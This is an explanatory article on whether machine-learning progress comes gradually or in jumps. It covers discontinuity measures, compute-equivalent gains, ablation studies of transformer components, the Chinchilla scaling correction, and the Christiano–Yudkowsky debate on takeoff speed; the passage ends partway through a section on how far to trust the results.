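# Sources of gradual and abrupt progress in machine learning

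## What gradual and abrupt progress mean

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer writes. Most progress in the field has come from many small gains, such as better settings, cleaner data and faster code. A few changes have mattered far more than the rest, and some abilities have appeared in new systems with little warning. Some observers therefore describe this history as gradual and others as abrupt, often more because they are considering different quantities than because they disagree about the facts.

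### How people train and tune a model

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Training usually starts from random weights. The training program feeds in text, compares the model's probabilities with the piece that came next, and computes the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted. For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct piece. It is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 3.0 if it was one twentieth. The program then calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats this with new text many thousands of times. Researchers count the total work in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations,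 and call it the training compute.

Before training starts, developers choose the model's hyperparameters. These include how far the weights move at each step (the learning rate), how many examples each step uses (the batch size) and how many layers of computation the model has. If the learning rate is too high, the loss fluctuates or rises sharply, and if it is too low, the compute runs out before the model has learned much.

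Tuning means choosing hyperparameters by trial. A person changes a setting, trains the model again, compares the loss or error rate on held-out data, and keeps or discards the change. In hyperparameter search, an algorithm proposes the settings and uses the results to propose new ones. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide for practitioners, describes tuning as a cycle in which each change that is kept becomes part of the baseline for the next round. Each round therefore starts from a configuration that earlier rounds have improved, which is one reason to expect modest gains.

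The comparison at the center of the cycle is hard to make fairly. To test whether more layers lower the error, for example, Google advises retuning the learning rate for every number of layers, because the best rate generally depends on the architecture. Otherwise the deeper model may do worse only because its learning rate suits a shallower one. Two runs with identical hyperparameters also end at different errors, because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. This variation alone can produce statistically significant differences, so a small gain from a single run may be due to chance. Most search algorithms still depend on human judgment, because they search within a range of settings that a person has chosen.

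### Three questions about abruptness

Progress can be gradual or abrupt in three senses. The first concerns the size of an invention, which is how much a new method contributes when everything else stays the same. The second concerns whether measured performance rises abruptly above its earlier trend. Such a rise is called a step, or discontinuity, whatever caused it. The third concerns the rate of progress, which changes when the slope of the trend changes lastingly, with or without a step.

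AI Impacts, a research group that has studied past technologies for clues about AI, measures steps in years. Take a score that has been rising by 10 points a year. Six months after the last record, a new system scores 25 points more. At the old rate those 25 points would have taken two and a half years. Only half a year has passed, so the system is two years ahead of trend, and that is the size of the discontinuity. In general:

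discontinuity in years = (gain since the last record ÷ previous gain per year) − years since the last record

Because of the subtraction, catching up after a stall doesn't count as a breakthrough. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* points out that if nothing improves for a hundred years and the whole century's expected progress then arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero. The division makes the result very sensitive to the old rate. If the score had been rising by 1 point a year, the same 25 points would have put the system 24.5 years ahead. A quantity that starts from nothing has no old rate to divide by, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes such cases.

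A celebrated invention can be only a modest advance on the earlier trend. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 percent of the images in the ImageNet contest, while every other entry since 2010 had mislabelled at least 25 percent. Its success turned much of the field towards deep neural networks. Yet AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it only three to six years ahead of trend. This estimate is rough because the trend is based on just two earlier contests.

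Conversely, computer chess had an abrupt jump that no single invention explains. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another, and in 2008 its top rating rose by about as much as it usually did in four years. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the association had moved some programs to a faster computer at the same time as a strong new program, Rybka 3, took the lead. Ratings on other lists, which had kept the same hardware, also jumped, but by less.

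The rate of progress can change without a large step, as it did in land speed records. Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, the yearly gain in the record rose from 1.8 miles per hour to 164. Yet AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of such cases, found no step equal to more than ten years of progress when it measured all the records against a straight line. Steps of 12 to 25 years appear only when the analyst divides the history into several shorter trends. Whether to do so is a matter of judgement, and AI Impacts' rule of thumb is that it generally takes two surprising points in a row, not one, to establish a faster trend.

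Recent language models show a step and a change of rate together. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later scores. On three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Epoch AI puts the slopes at 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024 and 6 for other models.

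OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models, scored 136.6 in September 2024, 6.6 points above the best score of three months earlier. At 6 points a year, the formula gives a lead of about eleven months. But that rate is based partly on models released after o1-mini. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the last record before o1-mini, the best score rose by only about 3 points a year, and at that rate the lead is two years. Neither figure is very reliable, because GPT-4's own score is uncertain by four or five points either way.

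The date of the bend is also uncertain. Epoch AI looked for a single break in the record scores and found that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024. That was five months before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI regards the two events as roughly coinciding, but the evidence for the acceleration is stronger than the evidence for its cause.

The threshold AI Impacts uses for the history of technology doesn't suit machine learning well. It calls a discontinuity "substantial" only if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. At 14 points a year, that would be a jump of 140 points, but the index rose only about 36 points in total between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The absence of ten-year jumps in such a fast-moving field is therefore weak evidence that progress has been smooth.

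If better AI speeds up AI research, each advance may come a little sooner than the one before. This much-discussed possibility would be a change in the rate of progress. AI Impacts notes that it would not strictly be a discontinuity, although a feedback loop that accelerated quickly enough would look much like one to the people living through it.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Many researchers measure the size of an invention by its compute-equivalent gain, which *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) credits to Davidson and colleagues. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write this gain as a function of compute. A new method B has gain f(C) over an old method A if B, trained with compute C/f(C), matches the performance of A trained with compute C.

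Suppose A needs 10²⁰ FLOPs to reach a loss of 3.0 and B needs 5 × 10¹⁹. Then f(10²⁰) = 2, and a laboratory that switches from A to B can get the same result with half the compute. If f is also 2 at larger amounts of compute, the laboratory can instead use B with the full 10²⁰ FLOPs and match what A would achieve with 2 × 10²⁰. The definition allows f to vary with compute, and gains that grow with compute turn out to be very important.

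Gundlach and colleagues use "method" broadly, to include the architecture, the learning-rate schedule, the optimizer (the rule that turns the loss into changes of weights) and the division of compute between model size and data. A better learning rate can therefore be compared with a new architecture by their compute-equivalent gains. If one method's loss levels off and the other's falls below that level, no amount of extra compute lets the first match the second, so f is undefined there. FlashAttention, a faster way of carrying out a standard operation in language models, saves time and energy but doesn't change the number of FLOPs, so it shows no gain by this measure.

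Measuring f directly requires matched training runs, which nobody has for most of the field's history. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the usual substitute, which is to estimate how much of the rise in capability is due to growth in training compute and attribute the remainder to better algorithms. Economists estimate productivity in much the same way. The remainder is a total that could come from one large invention or a thousand small adjustments, so this method cannot distinguish gradual progress from abrupt progress.

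### Why the choice of measure matters

An improvement equivalent to a large increase in compute can lower the loss only slightly. A scaling law is a fitted curve that gives loss as a function of compute, model size or data. For small models with the modern transformer architecture, which today's language models use, Gundlach and colleagues found that the reducible part of the loss, the part above a floor of 1.9, falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.093. On that curve, doubling the compute removes about 6 percent of the reducible part and takes a model from a loss of 2.90 to 2.84. An invention with f = 2, which would halve the compute needed for a training run, therefore changes the loss only in the second decimal place. Halving the reducible part would take roughly 1,700 times the compute, if the curve held that far.

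Test scores can also distort how fast progress appears, because a percentage cannot exceed 100. Epoch AI's mathematics index treats the chance of a right answer as an S-shaped function of ability. On such a curve, equal increases in ability might raise a model's score from 50 percent to 73, then to 88, then to 95, so steady improvement looks rapid in the middle of the range and slow near the top. A metric with a sharp threshold can make smooth improvement look sudden. The AlexNet estimate also depends on the scale used. AI Impacts got three years from the raw error rate, four from its logarithm and six from its reciprocal. It considered the last two more plausible because reducing an error rate from 50 percent to 49 is easier than reducing it from 2 percent to 1.

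The same problem arises when progress is measured by the length of task a system can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports a time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. If the horizon doubles every six months, a graph of it in hours curves upward more and more steeply, while a graph of its logarithm is a straight line, with no acceleration. Epoch AI takes the logarithm before it looks for acceleration, but the result still depends on the measure. It found a 40 percent speed-up from October 2024 in METR's horizon, and a 90 percent speed-up in its own index.

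Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure in its study, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks named WeirdML. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. The other three measures emphasize programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and training can use those checks. The acceleration on those measures may therefore be specific to such tasks. WeirdML may also have too little data to show an acceleration, because it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

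Whether a development counts as abrupt can depend on which quantity is measured, so a claim of abrupt progress is incomplete unless it specifies the quantity that jumped. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosives when measured by energy released per unit of weight. It found no clear advance in energy per unit of cost, though it calls the evidence for this weak.

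Historical records show jumps and changes in the rate of progress, but seldom their causes. Researchers have traced gains to particular changes using ablation experiments, comparisons of equally tuned methods, and the log of an open speed contest. Mathematics and head-to-head tests provide evidence about what hyperparameter search can find, while laboratory studies of training and models of feedback provide evidence about how a jump could arise.

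## Historical records: trends and departures from them

The broadest evidence on how often progress jumps comes from technologies other than AI. AI Impacts checked 38 trends in 21 areas for discontinuities, from the size of ships to deaths from syphilis. Its researchers started with inventions that sounded abrupt, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. They drew these from their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered a bounty. For each, they then looked for a measure with usable historical data, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day.

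To measure each discontinuity in years, the researchers usually extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve. The threshold was ten years for a substantial discontinuity and a hundred years for a large one. They also judged subjectively whether each jump was robust, meaning that it lay well outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. A jump could have a large calculated size and still fail this test if the data were sparse or noisy.

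In all, 63 events produced discontinuities of at least ten years, and ten of these events were both large and robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, divides the other 53 into five that were robust but worth less than a century, and 48 that occurred in trends too unclear for the departure to be remarkable. The ten clear cases are these:

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
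|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | The same | 1,335 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
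| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Large, robust jumps occurred in 32 percent of the trends and accounted for 14 percent of the progress in an average trend. AI Impacts looked where it expected to find jumps, so neither figure is an estimate for technology in general. It treats its results as a loose upper bound on the frequency of jumps in similar trends. The bound is approximate because AI Impacts covered some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside those years.

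The results also depend on the shape of the assumed trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, the steeper curve that warships of the period followed.

AI Impacts also found more discontinuities in features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in measures of how well the product does its main job. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the six trends in product performance had two in total, neither of them large. Machine learning benchmark scores are probably closer to measures of product performance, because developers try directly to raise them, but six trends are too few to support a firm conclusion.

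### Thresholds and new rates

Several of the ten jumps came from steady improvement that the record had not shown. Until 1919 no aeroplane could cross the Atlantic without stopping, so improvements in their speed did not affect the record for the fastest crossing. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liners in 1909. With enough range, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. Aeroplanes improved for another sixteen years before one had the range, and the first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the best liner.

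A ballistic missile must travel at thousands of miles per hour to cross an ocean. Grace argues that anyone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aeroplane speeds could therefore have predicted that the delivery record would jump once rockets reached that speed.

Fifteen of the 38 trends also had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. After YBa₂Cu₃O₇, for example, the record temperature for superconduction rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a discontinuity is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

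Only two of the trends concerned AI, the ImageNet error rate and the rating of the best chess program, and neither contained a ten-year jump. Grace found the chess record from 1984 to 2018 so smooth that the four-year jump of 2008 stands out on the graph. Elsewhere, AI Impacts dates the chess jump to 2007 and puts it at a little over five years, so even a smooth record leaves room for judgement. The chess record is good evidence that software can improve steadily for decades, but it provides little evidence about how often new machine learning methods produce jumps.

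### What Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of advanced AI, have drawn opposite lessons from this kind of history. Christiano argues that if a goal is valuable and progress towards it can be measured, many people will compete to reach it and try different approaches. Somebody will then usually build a poor version before anybody builds a good one, and the good version will beat its predecessor by a modest margin. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that Christiano therefore predicts world output will double over a four-year period before it ever doubles over a one-year period.

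Yudkowsky replies that some inventions have no useful poor version. Nobody had a slightly worse nuclear bomb the year before the first one, and the Wright brothers' achievement was building a machine that flew at all, after earlier ones had failed. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* states that different systems improve along different curves, and that some curves are very steep when the system first begins to work, as with Google's search engine.

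Yudkowsky also doubts that a smooth curve would give much warning. Alexander illustrates this with a hypothetical AI whose intelligence triples every year, though nobody can yet measure it well. A rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while a rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. A historian who later found the right scale would see both rises on the same straight line on a logarithmic graph.

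The evolution of humans from apes is the hardest case for Christiano, because a fairly small biological change produced language, science and technology. He answers that evolution was not selecting for those abilities, so easy improvements remained unused, whereas AI companies aim at useful abilities and would take such improvements early. The contrast in AI Impacts' data between product features and performance fits this answer. Carl Shulman, another researcher of AI's future, also sides with Christiano in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*. He cites AI Impacts' search for jumps and treats nuclear weapons as an extreme case within it.

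A method that improves faster than its rivals can arrive late even in a competitive field. Suppose an established method improves by 10 percent a year and a new one doubles every year. If the new method starts out worse and people measure both, the record starts rising faster when the new method overtakes the old one, but it doesn't jump. If people discover the new method only when it is already better, or if some threshold keeps it out of use until then, the record jumps. Christiano accepts that faster methods overtake slower ones, but he expects people in a well-funded field to notice and invest before that happens. A critic can reply that a method attracts little money while it is still worse, so many easy gains remain when investors change their minds.

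Christiano and Yudkowsky tested their views on EfficientZero, a 2021 program that learned Atari games from very little play. Its predecessor would have needed about four times as much play to do as well, according to an outside estimate. Christiano thought the true advantage might be larger, but he noted that earlier programs had probably improved two to four times a year on the same problem and that few people were working on it. Yudkowsky answered that the decisive advance in AI might also come from a neglected line of research. Their disagreement is therefore largely about how many people will be working in the relevant field, which cannot be determined from past trends.

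In a later exchange about algorithms, Christiano guessed that perhaps 10 percent of progress on problems people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from big jumps. He called this a rough impression and said he did not know the field deeply. AI Impacts' corresponding figure is 16 percent, but it includes only jumps of a century or more, in trends selected for their jumps. Christiano's idea of a big jump depends on how many people are working on the problem. Because of these differences, the similarity of the two numbers is weak support for either. According to Alexander, Christiano gives an abrupt outcome a probability of about one third.

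### Efficiency gains inferred from published models

For machine learning itself, a longer record is the compute that developers need to reach a given performance. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They inferred this from the size, amount of training data, performance and date of published models.

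Studies of this kind assume that performance depends on effective compute, E × C, where C is the compute a developer actually used and E is a software multiplier that grows by a constant factor every year. Comparing models from the same period shows how much performance rises with C, and comparing earlier and later models trained with similar resources shows how much it has risen for other reasons. Researchers use the first result to convert the second into an equivalent increase in compute, which they treat as growth in E.

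A 22,000-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.5-fold a year. In a review of such estimates, Epoch AI gives the study's central figure as threefold a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold, recalculated on updated data. Compounded over eleven years, a rate of 1.5-fold a year would produce a gain of less than 90-fold, and threefold a year would produce about 177,000-fold.

The exchange rate is a weak point. Parker Whitfill, who has made similar estimates, objected to the assumption that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time. Some have better algorithms and data, and if those laboratories also tend to use more compute, or less, the estimate mixes the effect of their software with the effect of their compute.

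Suppose one laboratory uses ten times the compute of another and scores 10 points higher. The fitted model attributes all 10 points to compute. If the score then rises by 10 points in a year with no extra compute, the model estimates a tenfold gain in software. But if 4 of the first 10 points came from the larger laboratory's better methods, ten times the compute adds only 6 points, and the year's gain was 46-fold. If the larger laboratory instead had worse methods, and the compute alone added 15 points, the gain was less than fivefold. The model can therefore understate or overstate software progress. Epoch AI's review acknowledges that true growth could be as much as nine times slower than estimated in one of the reviewer's own papers, which Whitfill criticised.

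Other researchers avoid some of these assumptions by choosing a level of performance and plotting how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. With few models at each level, this can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out roughly a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated, that is a fivefold gain every month, or about 244 million-fold a year.

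Estimates of software progress in Epoch AI's review range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including margins of error. The review gives a best guess of about tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. A simpler comparison supports at least the lower part of that range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the same training compute, which implies a gain of two to five times a year. Software has almost certainly improved fast, but the margins of error are so wide that even a doubling of the pace would be hard to detect.

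### Steps and changes of rate in recent models

Records of capability are better suited to detecting a change of pace, because they do not require separating software from compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before. Epoch AI gives scores of 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. At the faster trend's rate of 14 points a year, that 17-point gain would have taken about fourteen and a half months, but it took thirteen. Astra was therefore close to the faster trend, with no sign of a second acceleration.

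METR's time horizons also suggest a change of rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole series since 2019. A correction two months later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent, or about a month of progress at the faster rate. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (May 2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months for a stricter horizon, at which models succeed 80 percent of the time.

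The series has since reached the limit of what METR can measure. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March and reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours", but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. This result is consistent with a true value of 16 hours, which would be about five weeks of progress beyond Opus 4.6, and with one of 64 hours, which would be seven months of progress within a month or two. The latest part of the series therefore provides no evidence for or against a jump.

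Ho and Berg (2025), whose work Epoch AI includes in its review, estimated that early reasoning models brought gains equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in training compute on tests such as GPQA (difficult science questions) and MATH (mathematics problems). That equals about two years of software progress if software was otherwise improving threefold a year, or one year if it was improving tenfold a year.

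That range is close to the lead of eleven months to two years calculated earlier for o1-mini, but the two are not directly comparable. The index reflects growth in compute as well as better software, while Ho and Berg's figure concerns only certain tests and leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use each time they answer. Developers publish little about the compute they use for training after the initial stage of predicting text, so researchers cannot yet tell from public data how fast this later stage has been improving.

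### ARC-AGI-3: a jump over time and a change of harness

A single benchmark can show a much larger jump than an index, though part of the jump may come from how the test is run. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI score at release was 0.50 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. In the foundation's later results, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent on 24 July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September.

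The foundation also reported a score of 99.9 percent for Astra on the same day. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The 62.7 percent comes from the foundation's standard harness, which is not tailored to any one company's models, and it is the figure to compare with the earlier scores. For the 99.9 percent, the foundation used a harness with OpenAI's own context management features, which control what information is in the model's input during a long task.

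From July to September, the best comparable score rose by 32.5 points. The remaining 37.2 points are the difference between two ways of running the same model on the same day, so they are not a gain over time. The harness alone may not explain that difference, because a weaker model might have benefited less from the same features. To find out, testers would need to run an earlier model with equally good context management.

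Whether the September score departed from the trend depends on the scale. In percentage points, the best score rose by about 7.4 a month between March and July. At that rate the next 32.5 points would have taken more than four months, but they took six weeks, so Astra was about three months ahead of trend. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the score to its distance from 100, are commonly used to correct the distortion in percentages. On this scale the best score rose by about 1.1 a month up to July and 1.0 a month afterwards, so Astra was on trend.

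The rise from 0.50 to 30.16 percent is harder to classify. It was very large, but the test was new and the score started close to zero, so there was no earlier rate to compare it with. Three data points in six months are enough to show that progress was fast, but not whether it was abrupt.

### Many causes or few

Historical estimates give only the total gain in efficiency, so very different sets of inventions can fit the same smooth trend. A thousand changes that each raised efficiency by 1 percent would multiply it by about 21,000. Ten changes that each multiplied it by 2.7 would have about the same effect. The ten large changes might appear as steps in frequent measurements of one laboratory's models, but they would blur together in a collection of published models, because laboratories adopt a method at different times and outsiders often have to estimate how much compute each model used.

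Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would have increased about a millionfold in that time, but the two models' designs do not look different enough to explain such a gain.

Better data may explain part of the gain in efficiency. Developers once trained on largely unfiltered web text, but now they select it carefully and add text written by other models. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train BERT, so part of the saving comes from how the compute is counted. Where recent models also learn from larger ones, historical estimates may overstate the gain in efficiency.

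The other explanation is a few scale-dependent innovations, whose compute-equivalent gain grows with the amount of compute. A laboratory could adopt such an innovation once and then train larger models every year. Measured efficiency would keep rising smoothly, even if nobody invented anything else.

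## Ablation and scaling experiments: which changes produced the gains

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of the 22,000-fold gain by retraining language models with and without the changes researchers had made since 2012. On small models, all the changes they tested together produced less than a tenfold gain. They then trained models of many sizes and found that switching from LSTMs to transformers helped more as compute increased.

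A long short-term memory network (LSTM), the standard design for language models before 2017, processes text one piece at a time and carries information forward in a memory of fixed size. A transformer gives each piece of text direct access to all earlier pieces in its input and can process all pieces at once during training.

### Small gains that overlap

An ablation removes or reverts one component to measure what it contributed. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights and swapped in older components one at a time. They tried at least three learning rates for each version and measured the compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

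| Newer component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer's main operation | Normalization after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | SGD, an older and simpler optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
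| Best learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

Normalization rescales the numbers that pass between layers, a position encoding records the order of the words, and an activation function is the simple curve that each unit applies to its input. Each of these changes produced a smaller gain than doubling the compute.

The gains also overlapped. The researchers built an older-style transformer by reverting the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule together. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the curves they fitted to their results gave a factor of 1.33. Comparing individual training runs gave 2.7, so the amount of overlap is uncertain, though both figures are below 3.55. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the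 measured gain was 7.9.

This is probably because the parts of a design are suited to one another. Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might perform worse there than it did in the Model T, because the other parts weren't designed for it. Measuring each modern part this way would therefore overstate how much it contributed to progress since the Model T. Any list of separately measured improvements, including those AI companies keep, may overstate contributions for the same reason.

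Some changes are hard to test on such small models, so the researchers took rough values from other studies. They used a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which divide a model into many parts and use only a few of them for each piece of text. They used up to 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplying these factors by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, which is 290 times smaller than the historical estimate.

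### How one invention can look like steady progress

Gundlach and colleagues next trained modern transformers, older-style transformers and LSTMs, each in a range of sizes. The largest transformer had 29 million weights and the largest LSTM about 20 million. For each type of model, they tried eight learning rates at eleven sizes and fitted a curve to choose the rate for every later run.

The reducible part of the loss fell as a power of compute in all three model families, with exponents of −0.093 for modern transformers, −0.089 for older-style ones and −0.067 for LSTMs. The changes to the transformer since 2017 therefore shifted the curve but had little effect on its slope, whereas switching from LSTMs to transformers made the slope steeper. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

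The effect of a difference in slope can be calculated. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^−α for an old method and as C^−β for a new one, where C is compute and β is larger than α. The two curves cross at some amount of compute C₀. If the old method uses compute C, the new method can match it with a smaller amount C′, where

C′/C₀ = (C/C₀)^(α/β)

The compute-equivalent gain is C divided by C′, so

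f(C) = (C/C₀)^(1 − α/β)

If the ratio of the exponents is 0.8, the gain is (C/C₀)^0.2. It is 1 at the crossing point, 2.5 with 100 times more compute and 16 with a million times more. Gundlach and colleagues' exponents for LSTMs and modern transformers have a ratio of about 0.72, so the gain rises faster, by a factor of 3.6 for every hundredfold increase in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, the new method in the example with ratio 0.8 would appear to become 33 percent more efficient each year relative to the old one, even if nobody improved it.

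The apparent rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs. It doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that the mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by a constant factor of 2. A forecaster who extends the 63 percent trend would predict rapid progress even if no one improved on today's algorithms.

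Under the formula, a scale-dependent innovation could also cause a jump. In the example, a laboratory that adopts the new method at C₀ and increases its compute 4.1-fold a year would get the 16-fold gain gradually, over almost ten years. If nobody discovers the method until compute has grown a millionfold, the whole gain arrives at once.

Long delays of this kind may be unusual, because a better slope becomes easier to notice as compute grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical world where nobody had invented the transformer. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would beat a carefully tuned LSTM by a wide margin, so somebody would soon find it. A method is harder to discover if it performs worse than existing ones at the scale where researchers usually try out ideas. They would have little reason to test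 it with a lot of compute, and the jump would come when somebody did.

### What the extrapolation to 2023 found

At about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the compute used for notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply a total gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs. The separate gains multiply in this reconstruction, so counting doublings is the natural way to compare them.

| Source of gain | Gain | Doublings | Share of all doublings |
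|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to older-style transformers | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| All other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |

The transformer and the better balance between model size and data therefore account for 88 percent of the progress, measured in doublings. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the historical estimate. Better data, errors in the slopes and many small, untested inventions could all have contributed to the difference.

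When the slopes differ, these totals depend on which model's compute is held fixed. One way to measure how far behind an LSTM would now be is to fix the compute of an older-style transformer at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. On the fitted curves, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much compute to match it. This is close to the product of the first two gains in the table, so the reported figures seem to hold the transformer's compute fixed. But a developer still using an LSTM with 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs could match its performance with a transformer using about 1/230 of the compute.

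Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at small scale (10¹⁶ FLOPs), algorithms improved only about 20-fold over the whole period, less than the roughly 32-fold improvement they would expect from hardware in ten years. Developers with large compute budgets therefore gained far more from the same published ideas than developers with small ones.

### The Chinchilla correction: an expensive tuning error

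The second-largest gain came from correcting a mistake in tuning. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for this choice that favored larger models. Under it, a developer with 100 times more compute should make the model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, roughly tenfold each for the same increase in compute. Their rule is named after their model, Chinchilla.

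Gundlach and colleagues summarise several causes that later researchers found for the error. Kaplan and colleagues had used small models and had not counted all the weights. They had also kept the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises, the same length for every model. Not adjusting this hyperparameter to model size contributed to their wrong advice about much larger models.

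To estimate what the error cost, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss was correct:

L = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of text. They calculated the loss a developer would get by following the old rule, and then the least compute that could have reached the same loss. The gain from the correction is the compute used under the old rule divided by that minimum. Their formula gives a gain of almost exactly 1 at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, 1.2 at 10²⁰, 3.4 at 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. The error wasted almost no compute in the range that Kaplan and colleagues had tested.

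Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that this is partly why the correction took so long. The mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and finding it required a search over many expensive runs. In his view, people usually find nearly the best hyperparameters quickly, and this was the one important exception.

The correction shows that tuning can produce a large gain when the setting is a rule that developers apply at every scale. Developers can fix a wrong learning rate in the next experiment, but an error in the scaling rule wastes more compute with every larger model, and they can't detect it in small experiments. The actual waste is uncertain because nobody knows how many developers followed the 2020 rule. Gundlach and colleagues say that their calculation is not evidence of what caused past progress.

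### How far to trust the result

Estimates of the transformer's gain over LSTMs agree fairly well at 2017 levels of compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain of about 77-fold. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated about 60-fold, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* put it at 20- to 50-fold for training runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

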